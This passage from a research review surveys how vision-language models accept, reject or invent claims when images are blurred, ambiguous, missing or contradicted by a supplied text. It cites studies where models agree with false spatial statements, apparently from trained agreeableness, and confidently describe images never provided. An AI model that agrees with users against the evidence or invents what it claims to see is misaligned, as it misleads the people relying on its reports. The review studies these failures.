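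*PVFH-Bench* deals more directly with look-alikes. For each of 258 photographs, a model picked a visible object and an absent one that resembled it, such as a magazine where the photograph shows a newspaper. The questions then assumed the absent object was present and asked where it was, for example in the left or right half of the picture. Ten models rejected the premise 73 percent of the time on average when the absent object was chosen at random, but only 44 percent of the time when it was the look-alike. When asked simply whether the look-alike was present, they correctly answered "no" 78 percent of the time. Across the five models tested both with and without reasoning before answering, reasoning lowered the rejection of premises about look-alikes from 61 to 40 percent.

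Much of the drop from 73 to 44 percent probably comes from local evidence, because the model can mistake the newspaper for a magazine. But a magazine also suits a room with a newspaper better than a random object does, so scene fit may contribute. The benchmark doesn't vary how plausible a claimed position is, because its questions ask for a position without asserting one.

### Separating the scene from the object

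One way to separate scene fit from local evidence is to erase an object and leave the rest of the scene intact. If a model still reports the object, it must be relying on something other than the object's own pixels. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, did this with photographs of household objects, using software to fill the gaps with realistic background. They wanted to study how models use an object's own pixels, so they kept only the pairs in which a model recognised the object in the original and did not report it after the erasure. This excluded every pair in which a model still reported the erased object, so the remaining pairs can't show how often context alone leads to a detection.

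Their main experiment shows that a model can describe an object's position correctly without being able to locate it precisely, so a correct answer about position doesn't prove that the model examined that exact place. After the vision encoder had processed each photograph, they replaced the tokens covering an object with an average token with no specific content. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at drawing a box around the object fell from 85 to 20 percent, but its accuracy at choosing the object's relation to another object, such as "left of", fell only from 96 to 95 percent. This doesn't prove that the model guessed from the scene, because the tokens around the object may still have carried traces of it. When the replacement extended one token further out, accuracy on relations fell to 90 percent.

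Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisER*, tried to separate the sources of support inside the model. Their method scores each object that a model mentions in a description and flags low scores as likely inventions. It combines two measures:

visual evidence = fit between the object and its context × gate

visual reliance = support from the image / (support from the image + support from earlier words)

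The gate depends on how strongly the internal states of individual image tokens point to the object's name. In one example, a model mentions toothbrushes in a bathroom that has none. Toothbrushes fit the scene, but visual reliance is low because the model drew mostly on the words already written. In another, a model mentions a ski in a picture of a skateboarder. The poles and the body's motion make visual reliance high, but visual evidence is low because no part of the image points specifically to a ski.

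The ski illustrates a problem with comparing a model's answers with and without an image. A photograph of a bathroom makes a toothbrush more likely even if no toothbrush is visible, so a rise in acceptance after adding the photograph may reflect only the scene. The gate in *VisER* only partly addresses this. Its value is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the object-specific evidence divided by its usual level. The gate is 0.73 with the usual amount of evidence and 0.5 with none, so an object that suits the scene perfectly keeps at least half of its score for fit.

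Across four older models on MSCOCO, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' method ranked a real object above an invented one 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the best earlier method. This result favors treating the sources of support separately, although the gain is small. The method considers only objects that the model mentioned. To assess a claim supplied by the user, it would have to include the user's message in the support from words, which *VisER* leaves out.

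### A monitor in the kitchen

A study of reflections in people's eyes shows the effect of an assumed scene most clearly. For *EyeQ*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) photographed the eyes of ten people with a smartphone and had Gemini 3 Flash list the objects reflected in them. The reflections were faint and usually only 150 to 300 pixels across before enhancement. The model identified the kitchen as an office in 62 percent of trials, and it often listed objects that belong in an office. The researchers then repeated the analysis with one extra sentence, "The user is in a kitchen".

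| Object listed in the kitchen trials | Probable source in the reflection | No scene stated, % | Kitchen stated, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Open fridge or bright window | 86 | 2 |
| Desk | Countertop or cutting board | 82 | 0 |
| Keyboard | None found | 46 | 0 |
| Tap | A real tap | 2 | 56 |
| Sink | A real sink | 2 | 34 |

There was some local evidence for the monitor and the desk, since a bright rectangle could be a monitor, a window or an open fridge, but there was none for the keyboard. The model apparently inferred an office from the misread shapes and then added an object that offices usually contain. The set-up encouraged this because the model analysed the pictures in batches and received only the text of its earlier conclusions. Once it had listed "monitor", it couldn't check it against the original picture.

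Stating the scene cut the number of wrong objects across the office, kitchen and outdoor trials from 433 to 210. Most of the remaining errors in the kitchen trials were objects that suit a kitchen, and the most common object with no visible source was now a microwave. Lee and colleagues argue that the sentence helped the model interpret ambiguous shapes and didn't just prompt it to list typical contents, because the model never listed the fork or the pot. That rules out the crudest guessing, but nearly every kitchen has a tap and a sink, so a guess about either would usually count as correct.

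"The user is in a kitchen" is also a supplied claim, and in this study it was always true. Telling the model that someone in an office was in a kitchen would show whether it reported taps and sinks that weren't there or rejected the claim because of a monitor's reflection.

### False statements about position

In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) tested models on statements that put things in the wrong place. The test, MATS, has two main measures. The spatial consistency score is the percentage of cases in which a model changes its verdict when a statement is reversed, for example from "the red car is left of the blue truck" to "right of". The incorrect agreement rate is the percentage of absurd statements, such as "the couch is above the teddy bear", that the model calls true.

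| Model | Kind | Spatial consistency, % | Incorrect agreement, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Generative | 1 | 78 |
| Qwen-VL-chat | Generative | 3 | 75 |
| CLIP | Contrastive | 57 | 12 |
| SigLIP | Contrastive | 68 | 8 |

A generative model writes an answer, while a contrastive one scores how well a text matches an image. Random guessing would give a consistency of 50 percent. The generative models scored 1 and 3 percent, so they almost always gave the same verdict whichever way round the statement was. Thube suspects that training models to be agreeable causes this. Copying LLaVA's internal activity from a case where it rejected an absurd statement into a case where it accepted one corrected 23 percent of the errors, mostly through the layers that combine text and image.

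However, some of the gap between the generative and contrastive models may come from their different tasks. The generative models judged one statement at a time, so they could call both versions true. The contrastive models chose the better match from two texts, so a general tendency to agree couldn't affect their answers. Both generative models also date from 2023, and the width of the error margins implies fewer than 100 reversed pairs per model. The high agreement rates show that an implausible position didn't stop these models from accepting a false claim. But MATS has no matching set of false statements with plausible positions, so it can't show whether plausibility would have made agreement even more common.

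In the closest recent study, *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave five models street photographs with a true but imprecise hint, "I took this photo near X", where X was 0.5 to 6 kilometres away. The models relied on the hint about equally often whether X was near or far, with a difference of less than 3 percentage points. For photographs with few readable clues, the typical error was as large as the distance to X, which means the models were repeating the hint. For more readable photographs, the typical error was 24 to 69 percent of that distance.

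In a second task, the models judged whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a claimed location. None reached a d′ of 1, the level at which an unbiased judge would be right about 69 percent of the time. When they wrongly accepted a location, they gave a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84 percent of cases. These results suggest that a stated place influences models most when the image is hard to read. However, the results concern where the photographer stood, and a model can't tell from a place's name how far that place is from the camera.

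### An experiment on stated positions

No published study appears to vary the plausibility of a supplied position while keeping the image and the object the same. Judging from studies of scene fit and look-alikes, a model is likely to accept a bird on the wire more readily than a bird in the sink, especially if the image contains a speck it could mistake for a bird.

A direct test would independently vary whether the stated place is plausible and whether that part of the image is clearly empty or ambiguous. Two versions of the kitchen and garden photograph could cover all four combinations. In one, the wire and the sink are both bare. In the other, each has a dark smudge of the same size and contrast that people can't identify. The image contradicts the claim about the bird when the stated place is bare, and leaves it unsupported when there is a smudge.

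Results from birds alone could have other explanations. A model might be more likely to accept any claim that places something on a wire, or "a bird on the wire" might be a familiar phrase. Adding a cup, which is plausible in the sink and implausible on the wire, addresses the first problem because each object and each place then appears equally often in plausible and implausible claims. Using many other pairs of objects and places would reduce the effect of any one phrase.

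Different ways of judging the claims would produce different patterns of acceptance:

| How the model judges claims | Plausible, smudge | Implausible, smudge | Plausible, empty | Implausible, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs plausibility against the image | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Rejects only visible conflicts | Often | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Relies on plausibility alone | Often | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
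| Agrees with everything | Often | Often | Often | Often |

A model with asymmetric skepticism would accept claims about smudges more often than claims about empty places. Comparing this gap for plausible and implausible places would show whether plausibility widens it. With 400 independent claims in each of the four groups and acceptance rates near 50 percent, the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

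As with the wedding present, plausibility should affect a model's answer when it is asked whether there is a bird, but not when it is asked whether the photograph shows one. The test should also include photographs with a real, clearly visible bird in each place, to expose models that deny anything unusual. *ORIC*'s results suggest that some models would miss the bird in the sink.

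## Blur, low resolution and small objects

Suppose a stove dial points to 7, and someone says it points to 4. A photograph of the stove contradicts the claim if a viewer can read the dial. If the photograph is out of focus, or the dial covers only a few pixels, nobody can read the number, so the photograph neither contradicts nor supports the claim.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses a language model to label why each of 926 questions can't be answered from its image. For 52 percent of the questions, the relevant thing was too small or too low in resolution, and for 11 percent, text in the image was unreadable. A question could have more than one label.

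### How a number shrinks to two pixels

A sharp photograph can lose the detail a question depends on before it reaches the model. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested some models that receive every image at a fixed size, 336 pixels for LLaVA-1.5 and 224 for InstructBLIP. Suppose the kitchen photograph is 2,000 pixels wide and the number on the dial is 12 pixels tall. Shrinking the photograph to a width of 336 pixels leaves the number 2 pixels tall. At 224 pixels, the number is barely more than 1 pixel tall, too small for any viewer to tell a 4 from a 7.

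A larger input only partly solves the problem. At Gemma 3's 896-pixel input size, the number would be about 5 pixels tall, but each image token covers a 56-by-56-pixel square, so the number would fill only a tiny part of it.

Shrinking an image also reduces blur, which can mislead anyone who tests models on blurred pictures. A blur with a radius of 8 pixels on the 2,000-pixel photograph has a radius of 1.3 pixels after the reduction to 336. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blurring full-size images, or adding random noise to them, had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP, but that degrading the images after resizing had a clear effect.

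Standard severity levels can be misleading too. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 everyday photographs and measured its thickness by how far a person could see through it. They estimated that visibility at the five fog levels of a widely used benchmark is 55 to 110 metres. The five small models they tested named objects about as well at those levels as in clear pictures. Accuracy fell halfway to chance only at 12 to 16 metres, in thicker fog than the benchmark includes, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would conclude that fog hardly matters.

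### Losing a contradiction without gaining support

Suppose the dial has ten settings, all equally likely before anyone looks. A viewer reads the setting correctly with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If the viewer reads a 7, the probability that the dial points to 7 is r, and the probability that it points to 4 is (1 − r) / 9.

| Photograph | r | Probability of "points to 7" | Probability of "points to 4" |
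|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Blurred | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Illegible | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Blur makes the false claim up to 45 times more probable, but never more probable than it was before anyone saw the image. A blurred image contradicts the false claim less, but does not support it. Blur also weakens the image's support for the true claim, and when the dial is illegible, the two claims are equally probable.

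Blur can make a model with asymmetric skepticism more likely to accept a false claim. The invented model described earlier accepts 95 percent of supported claims, 60 percent of unsupported ones and 5 percent of contradicted ones. If blur makes the dial illegible, both the true and the false claim about it become unsupported, and the model's acceptance rate for the false one rises from 5 to 60 percent. A careful model would stop accepting the true claim and still not accept the false one.

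### Weighing a passage against a blurred image

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) give the most detailed account of how blur shifts a model toward a supplied claim. They assembled 2,765 questions about scanned documents, photographs and street scenes, each with an image that supported one answer and a short passage that supported another. One question is about the brand of skis a man is using. The image shows Fischer skis, but the passage gives the brand as Rossignol.

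They then degraded the two sources separately. They used six levels of blur, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and six levels of text noise, from none to replacing every word with a random one. Combining them gave 36 conditions for each question. They had first resized all the images to about 276,000 pixels, so that a given blur would have roughly the same effect on a document scan as on a photograph.

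Their model of the results is a single equation:

s_J = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π_0

Every term except the two weights is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means the two answers are equally likely, a positive value means the passage's answer is more likely, and a negative value means the image's is.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s_J | The VLM's preference between the two answers when it has both the passage and the image |
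| π_0 | Its preference when it has only the question, which serves as the prior |
| e_T | How far the passage alone moves the preference away from π_0 |
| e_V | How far the image alone moves it, normally a negative number |
| β_T, β_V | The weights the VLM gives to the passage and the image |

The equation comes from Bayes' rule. If the passage and the image are independent evidence, the odds after seeing both are the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio for each. Taking logarithms gives s_J = e_T + e_V + π_0. The weights allow for a VLM that systematically gives one source more or less influence than Bayes' rule would. They are fixed for a given VLM and dataset, while e_T and e_V vary with the question and the level of degradation.

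Barua and colleagues measured e_T, e_V and π_0 by giving the VLM the passage alone, the image alone or neither. They fitted the weights only on conditions with at most one degraded source, then predicted s_J for new questions with both sources degraded. The table shows R², the share of the variation in s_J that each rule predicted.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
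|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow whichever source is more decisive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence with both weights fixed at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Cue combination (the equation above) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Cue combination plus an interaction term | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Cue combination with a free weight for the prior and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

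Cue combination clearly beats the first two rules, so these VLMs blend the sources instead of choosing one, and they don't weight them as Bayes' rule requires. The two more flexible rules at best tie with it or beat it narrowly, which is a reason to prefer the simpler equation. Weights from the blur experiment also predicted behaviour almost as well as freshly fitted ones when the researchers damaged the inputs in other ways, by blacking out pixels and replacing the passage with vaguer versions of itself.

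These scores describe the probabilities a VLM assigns to two given answers, not necessarily what it would write. When the VLMs could reason before choosing between the answers, their choice agreed with the sign of s_J 75 to 82 percent of the time, excluding cases where the choice changed with the order of the options.

### The dial and the note

An invented example shows how blur can reverse an answer. A note says that the dial points to 4, and the photograph shows 7. Let β_T = 0.5 and β_V = 0.8, which are close to the weights for Qwen3.5-4B on documents. The note contributes e_T = 4, and the model has a slight prior preference for 4, with π_0 = 0.2. In the sharp photograph, e_V = −4, so

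s_J = 0.5 × 4 + 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 = −1.0

The probability of choosing the note's answer over the image's is 1 / (1 + e^(−s_J)), or 0.27. Blur changes only e_V, moving it closer to zero.

| Photograph | e_V | s_J | Probability of "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | −4 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Slightly blurred | −2.75 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Blurred | −1 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Illegible | 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 |

The answer flips at e_V = −2.75, when the image still contains most of its original evidence for 7. Similarly, on real documents, a blur of just 2 pixels moved Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the passage's. It shifted more gradually on photographs and street scenes, probably because their answers depend less on fine print.

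In this example the model gives the image more weight than the note but still follows the note. Barua and colleagues use this to explain earlier reports that VLMs have a "blind faith in text". Across their models and datasets, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the undamaged images, because a passage states its answer outright while an image needs interpreting. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the passage only 56 to 68 percent of the weight they gave the image, yet a strong enough passage could still determine the answer. But e_T measures how far a passage moves the model, not how reliable its writer is, so a confident guess and an eyewitness report could have the same e_T.

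### What the equation implies for a silent image

If an image says nothing about which answer is right, e_V is zero and the equation becomes

s_J = β_T e_T + π_0

The supplied claim and the prior then together determine the answer. With the same weights and note as before, the probability of the note's answer depends on the image and the prior as follows.

| | Image contradicts the note (e_V = −4) | Image is silent (e_V = 0) |
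|---|---|---|
| Plausible claim (π_0 = 0.2) | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Implausible claim (π_0 = −3) | 0.01 | 0.27 |

This looks like asymmetric skepticism, and plausibility makes acceptance more likely in both columns. But the difference between the columns doesn't by itself show that a model gives a claim too much weight, because any model that gives the image a positive weight would show some difference, even one that followed Bayes' rule exactly.

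Every image in the study originally contradicted its passage, so extending the findings to images that neither support nor contradict a claim is an inference. The most extreme conditions come close to this case, since the blackout experiment included completely black images. But a clear photograph that doesn't show a detail may affect a model differently. In ClueProbe, models abstained far more often on black clips than on clear ones that lacked the answer. The equation also compares only two answers, so it can't measure how often a model would reply that the photograph doesn't settle the question.

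Blur destroys small details first and leaves large shapes, so a viewer may still recognise a kitchen after the dial has become illegible. The details that remain visible can strengthen a model's expectations about those that don't, as when Gemini 3 Flash described faint reflections in an eye as an office. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers that cows are eating hay, although the correct answer is grains. As the picture becomes more blurred, the model keeps the same answer but stops citing the image to explain it and instead cites what cows usually eat.

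### Clear images and strong expectations

Vankadaru and DuTell studied conflicts between an image and a model's prior expectations, without a misleading passage. In one picture, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder instead of the parrot that most models' priors favor. The image "wins" if the model prefers "eagle", and the prior wins if it prefers "parrot". They tested eleven open models on about 400 conflicts each, using only those in which the model chose the expected answer without the image.

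They described the results with

log-odds that the image wins = a log τ − b π + c

Here τ is the clarity of the image, which falls as blur or noise increases, and π is the strength of the model's preference for the expected answer without an image. The weights a and b measure how much each matters, and c is a constant. Clarity reliably affected all eleven models. Prior strength reliably affected ten, and its effect on Gemma-3-12B was uncertain.

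The effects of blur and the model's prior add in log-odds, so a given amount of blur multiplies the odds that the model follows the image by about the same factor whether the prior is weak or strong. In the seven experiments that used a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the share of conflicts in which the model followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong.

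However, clarity and prior strength together explained only 3 to 10 percent of the variation in whether models followed the image or their prior. The study by Barua and colleagues reported 69 to 86 percent, though the figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The gap is likely due in part to how the studies measured clarity. Barua and colleagues measured how much evidence each model still got from each blurred image. Here, τ depends only on the amount of blur, and the same blur can erase a small bird while leaving a large one easy to recognise. The amount of blur in a photograph is therefore a weak predictor of whether a model will misread a particular object in it.

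Three commercial models relied on the image much more often. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that the image won.

| Model | Sharp image | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92 | 84 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95 | 91 |

Clarity had a reliable effect on all three models, but prior strength clearly mattered only for GPT-6.1 Sol. The measure of prior strength was rough, because Vankadaru and DuTell had to estimate the commercial models' priors from those of the open models. They also asked for a single fitting word, which gave the models little opportunity to answer that they couldn't tell.

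### Damaging and restoring one object

Most of the image's influence came from the object that contradicted the expectation. Blurring only that object, such as the eagle in one picture, moved every open model toward the expected answer. Turning the object grey also affected most models, while greying an area of the same size elsewhere had little effect. In four models, shrinking the object to half its size also weakened the image's influence.

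The reverse experiment gave the same result. Vankadaru and DuTell started from a heavily blurred picture and restored the original pixels of the object, typically a tenth of the image. The image's win rate rose by 10 to 35 points in all nine models. For LLaVA-1.5 it rose from 38 to 73 percent, close to the 78 percent for the fully sharp picture. Restoring an equal area elsewhere changed the rate by −2 to +6 points.

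Sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast did not reliably make models follow the image over their priors more often, although Vankadaru and DuTell had predicted it would. The share of answers that followed the image changed by −4.5 to +0.8 points. Cropping the picture to the object lowered that share by 2 to 13 points in eight of the nine models. It corrected 13 to 29 percent of the answers that had followed the prior, but introduced errors into 7 to 19 percent of the much larger number of answers that had followed the image.

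Cropping could still help with the dial despite these results. The objects in this test were fairly large, so most models could already make them out, whereas a crop from the original kitchen photograph would give the model more pixels of the dial. Sharpening only exaggerates whatever detail remains. The restoration experiment isn't a practical repair because it used original pixels, which someone with only a blurred photograph wouldn't have.

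### From the object to the answer inside the network

A model can also receive the necessary detail and fail to use it. Vankadaru and DuTell traced the object's influence by running a model on a colour picture while replacing some of its internal values with those from a greyscale copy. The replacement affected the answer when made at the image tokens in early layers, and at the position where the model produces its answer in later layers. This shift occurred between 53 and 74 percent of the way through the network.

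The researchers then looked for the attention heads that carry the evidence into the answer. An attention head is a small component that moves information from one position in the sequence to another. In seven of the eight model designs, disabling the 20 most important heads reversed 4 to 25 percent of the answers that had followed the image rather than the prior. Amplifying those heads threefold corrected 12 to 33 percent of the answers that had followed the prior in nine models, but on a second dataset it made more correct answers wrong than the researchers had decided in advance to allow.

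The evidence took the same route through the model when the image agreed with the model's priors. The model therefore doesn't seem to use a separate conflict-handling mechanism to override images that contradict its priors. Such a mechanism might have been easy to switch off.

Zhou and colleagues found further signs that models fail to use detail they have encoded. They used pictures of altered animals, such as ones with an extra leg, and trained small classifiers to read the count from a model's internal values. In 63 percent of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the familiar count, a classifier had strongly favoured the true count at some middle layer, and sharper input can't fix errors of this kind.

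### Whether models recognise a poor image

A model that can't make out what an image shows should say so, but many models guess unless the prompt offers an alternative. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, degraded 1,000 photographs with noise, blur or pixelation and asked six models to sort them into ten categories. Given a very noisy picture of a cat, three of the models answered "dog", "person" and "automobile". When the prompt allowed "unknown" for ambiguous images, the same three models chose it.

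When the prompt told models they could reject an image, they rejected more images as the noise increased, and they were much more accurate on the images they did classify. Some of the larger models rejected very noisy images even without that instruction. The models evidently had some information about image quality that a plain prompt did not bring out.

The method failed on photographs of galaxies. The models became less accurate as human volunteers disagreed more about a galaxy's shape, but letting them answer "unknown" hardly helped. Wang and Nalisnick also had the models write 20 captions per image. The captions varied more as everyday photographs became noisier, but not as galaxies became more ambiguous. A model may need detailed knowledge of a subject to detect that an image of it is unclear.

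A model that is allowed to reject images can also reject too many. In another test, models received 1,000 real heart traces and 500 drawings of random lines, and could answer "unknown" for anything that wasn't a usable trace. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but only 36 percent of its rejections were correct, which implies that it also rejected nearly 900 of the real traces.

Newer small models show the same dependence on the prompt. Fauzan and Surya asked five of them to name an object inside a red box from four options. At a visibility of just under 2 metres, the models were right about a quarter of the time, no better than chance, but four of them still assigned an average probability of 68 to 84 percent to their chosen answer. When asked for its confidence, Qwen3-VL-2B gave 90 percent. When the prompt told it to give a low number if the image was too unclear, it gave 96 percent.

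The same model behaved sensibly when the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At a visibility of 8 metres, it chose this option for 85 percent of the questions, but when offered a plain "I don't know" instead, it chose that for only 53 percent. For some models, an option that gives the reason for abstaining works better than a general one. However, SmolVLM2-2.2B chose the more specific wording for 96 percent of the clear photographs, so its abstentions in fog don't show whether it detected the fog.

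Stronger models have difficulty with small or blurred details too, as GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in ClueProbe.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) sets out a test that blurs one element of a scientific figure and scores separately whether the model admits the problem and whether it guesses anyway. A simple count of abstentions can miss answers that do both, such as "the label is blurred, but it says 40". The test also distinguishes text that nobody could recover from text that a reader could work out from the rest of the figure, where a specific answer may be justified.

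### Yes-or-no claims in fog

Fauzan and Surya asked models to judge claims, and the results counted against asymmetric skepticism. Half of the questions, such as "Is the object inside the red box a dog?", named the right object and half named a wrong one. The table compares abstentions on these questions and on the naming questions, at a visibility of 8 metres.

| Model | Abstains when naming the object, % | Abstains on yes-or-no claims, % |
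|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85 | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 97 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 92 | 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 9 |

In the thickest fog, these models answered "no" to nearly every claim, true or false, although the image no longer showed enough to justify rejecting them.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports a similar tendency in a LLaVA model. With much of each image covered in black, the model denied 39 percent of the objects present, up from 8 percent, but its false "yes" answers rose only from 4 to 5 percent. Without any image, it answered "no" every time.

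The same tendency may explain a result from Zhou and colleagues, who blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps. Depending on the model, between 29 and 48 percent of the answers stayed the same at every step, even though the last step made outlines unrecognisable. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, about half the answers never changed, and 93 percent of those were correct. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect an object would produce this pattern, because its correct denials would stay the same however blurred the image was.

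Other models instead tend to accept claims when they get no visual information. Llama 3.2 accepted most claims paired with a black image, and two of three models in ClueProbe accepted most suggested answers without the video. The wording of the claims may explain part of this difference. Llama 3.2 had to label statements, and the suggestions in ClueProbe often leaned toward "yes", while a neutral question about a dog provides almost no evidence that there is one. For such a question, e_T and e_V in the cue-combination equation would both be close to zero. The prior would then determine the answer, and it favors "no" because any particular kind of object is unlikely to be the one in the box.

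This explanation is untested, because the studies used different models, images and tasks. A direct test would show a model the same blurred dial twice, once with the question "Does the dial point to 4?" and once with the statement "The dial points to 4", with the option to abstain each time.

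## How the pattern differs from hallucination

A model that reads "4" off an illegible dial states something the photograph doesn't support. Many researchers would call that a hallucination whether the user suggested the number or the model produced it. Others would reserve the word for false answers.

### Two definitions

Researchers first used the word "hallucination" for machine translations that had little to do with the source text, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Summarization researchers later distinguished two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one can't be verified from the source but may still be true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine. A summary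 reporting that the regulator rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination. One that adds a price the article never mentions would contain an extrinsic one. When the source is an image, intrinsic hallucinations correspond to claims the image contradicts, and extrinsic ones to claims it doesn't support.

Some studies count both contradicted and unsupported claims as hallucinations. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, includes medically plausible phrases that have no real connection to the scan. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as text inconsistent with the image or with established world knowledge. Read literally, this definition excludes the claim that a pictured kettle was a wedding present, which conflicts with neither.

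Liu and colleagues make the narrow definition precise by labeling every claim in an answer true, false or unknown relative to a "reference world", which is whatever the evaluator treats as the truth. An answer is a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false. If the photograph is the whole reference world, the claim about the wedding present is unknown and therefore not a hallucination. If the reference world includes the household's history, whether the claim is a hallucination depends on who bought the kettle. The definition then counts only wrong guesses as hallucinations, even though the photograph doesn't support the correct ones either.

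*HalluWorld* (2026) applies this definition to grid worlds, chess and computer terminals, where the evaluator knows the complete state of the world. That makes scoring reliable, but it avoids the difficulty with photographs, where the evaluator often doesn't know the truth either.

### A beach in Thailand and a street in Paris

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the clearest guides to the broad definition of hallucination. It tells annotators to mark anything inaccurate or "more specific than it should be, given the provided image". The dataset contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, most from five VLMs and the rest from people imitating them, and three annotators marked the hallucinated words in each.

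Under this guide, "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but "This is a street in Paris" is not one if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The tower doesn't prove the location, since replicas exist, but it makes Paris far more likely, whereas palm trees and sand fit many countries. The guide therefore requires enough evidence to support a claim, but not proof. Annotators should also mark "teacher" in "The man is a teacher" as a hallucination unless the image makes it very clear, for instance by showing him in front of a class.

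| Answer | Hallucination if only contradictions count? | Hallucination if anything ungrounded counts? |
|---|---|---|
| "The kettle is blue" (it is red) | Yes | Yes |
| "This is a beach in Thailand" (generic beach) | No | Yes |
| "This is a street in Paris" (Eiffel Tower in view) | No | No |
| "No, the kettle was not a wedding present" | No | Yes |

Even a single study can mix up the two definitions. Mickus and colleagues also had a model, Gemma 3 27B, label the answers, and the prompt they gave it describes hallucinations as text that "contradicts the image". A model that followed this sentence literally would not label the beach in Thailand a hallucination, although the prompt's description of one category also mentions unsupported actions.

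Annotators found the broad definition hard to apply consistently. Their agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for answers written by people. The five labels they used (invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting and other) don't separate unsupported claims from contradicted ones.

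### Invented content and accepted content

Under the broad definition, a model that describes a photograph as showing a wedding present is hallucinating, even if it is repeating what the user said. In a typical hallucination, the model generates the unsupported content itself, as when it describes a beach and adds "in Thailand", whereas in asymmetric skepticism it accepts unsupported content that someone gave it.

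Researchers don't usually distinguish false claims a model invents from false claims it accepts from a question. POPE names an object in its question and counts a wrong "yes" as an object hallucination. In an example from Mickus and colleagues, someone asks in French what the black sheep is doing, and the model replies that it is grazing with its head lowered. All three annotators marked both "black sheep" and the grazing as inventions, meaning things not in the image, although the model invented the grazing and took the sheep from the question.

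Many answers both accept an unsupported claim and hallucinate a detail. If a photograph shows only the corner of a rug and someone asks what colour the cat is, the answer "black" accepts that there is a cat and invents its colour. The best way to handle such an answer is to split it into separate claims and record whether each came from the question or the model. A single score for the whole answer hides this difference, and so does a partial correction. Telling the model that the cat's colour isn't visible doesn't correct the assumption that the photograph shows a cat.

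Other cases are harder to split:

- A model may repeat a claim it would have made anyway. Suppose it answers "a fork" 20 percent of the time when asked what is next to a plate, and 60 percent of the time when the user adds "I think it's a fork". The suggestion accounts for about 40 of those 60 points, but nobody can tell which individual answers it caused.
- An invention can become a supplied claim later, as the monitor did when Gemini 3 Flash received its own earlier conclusions about reflections in people's eyes.
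- A denial can be an invention. A model that replies "no, it was a retirement present" has rejected the user's claim and replaced it with an equally unsupported one.

Distinguishing this pattern from hallucination by the origin of the error therefore depends on what the model would have answered without the claim. Testing this requires asking the same question with and without the claim, which most hallucination tests don't do.

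### Descriptions of images nobody provided

The clearest inventions are descriptions of images that don't exist. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without any image. They call a response a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing uncertainty or noting that the image is absent. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions that benchmarks often use, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

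The answers can be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number for a car it had not been shown. When asked what language a newspaper was in, it answered Spanish in one configuration and Chinese in another, and cited words it had supposedly read on the page.

For Asadi and colleagues, a hallucination adds ungrounded details within a valid frame, such as an extra object in a real photograph, while a mirage invents the frame too. But the user supplies part of the frame. The question about the fracture presupposes both an X-ray and a fracture, and the model accepts both before inventing the type of fracture. A mirage is thus another mixed case, and a striking one, because the lack of an image in the input contradicts the presupposition that there is one.

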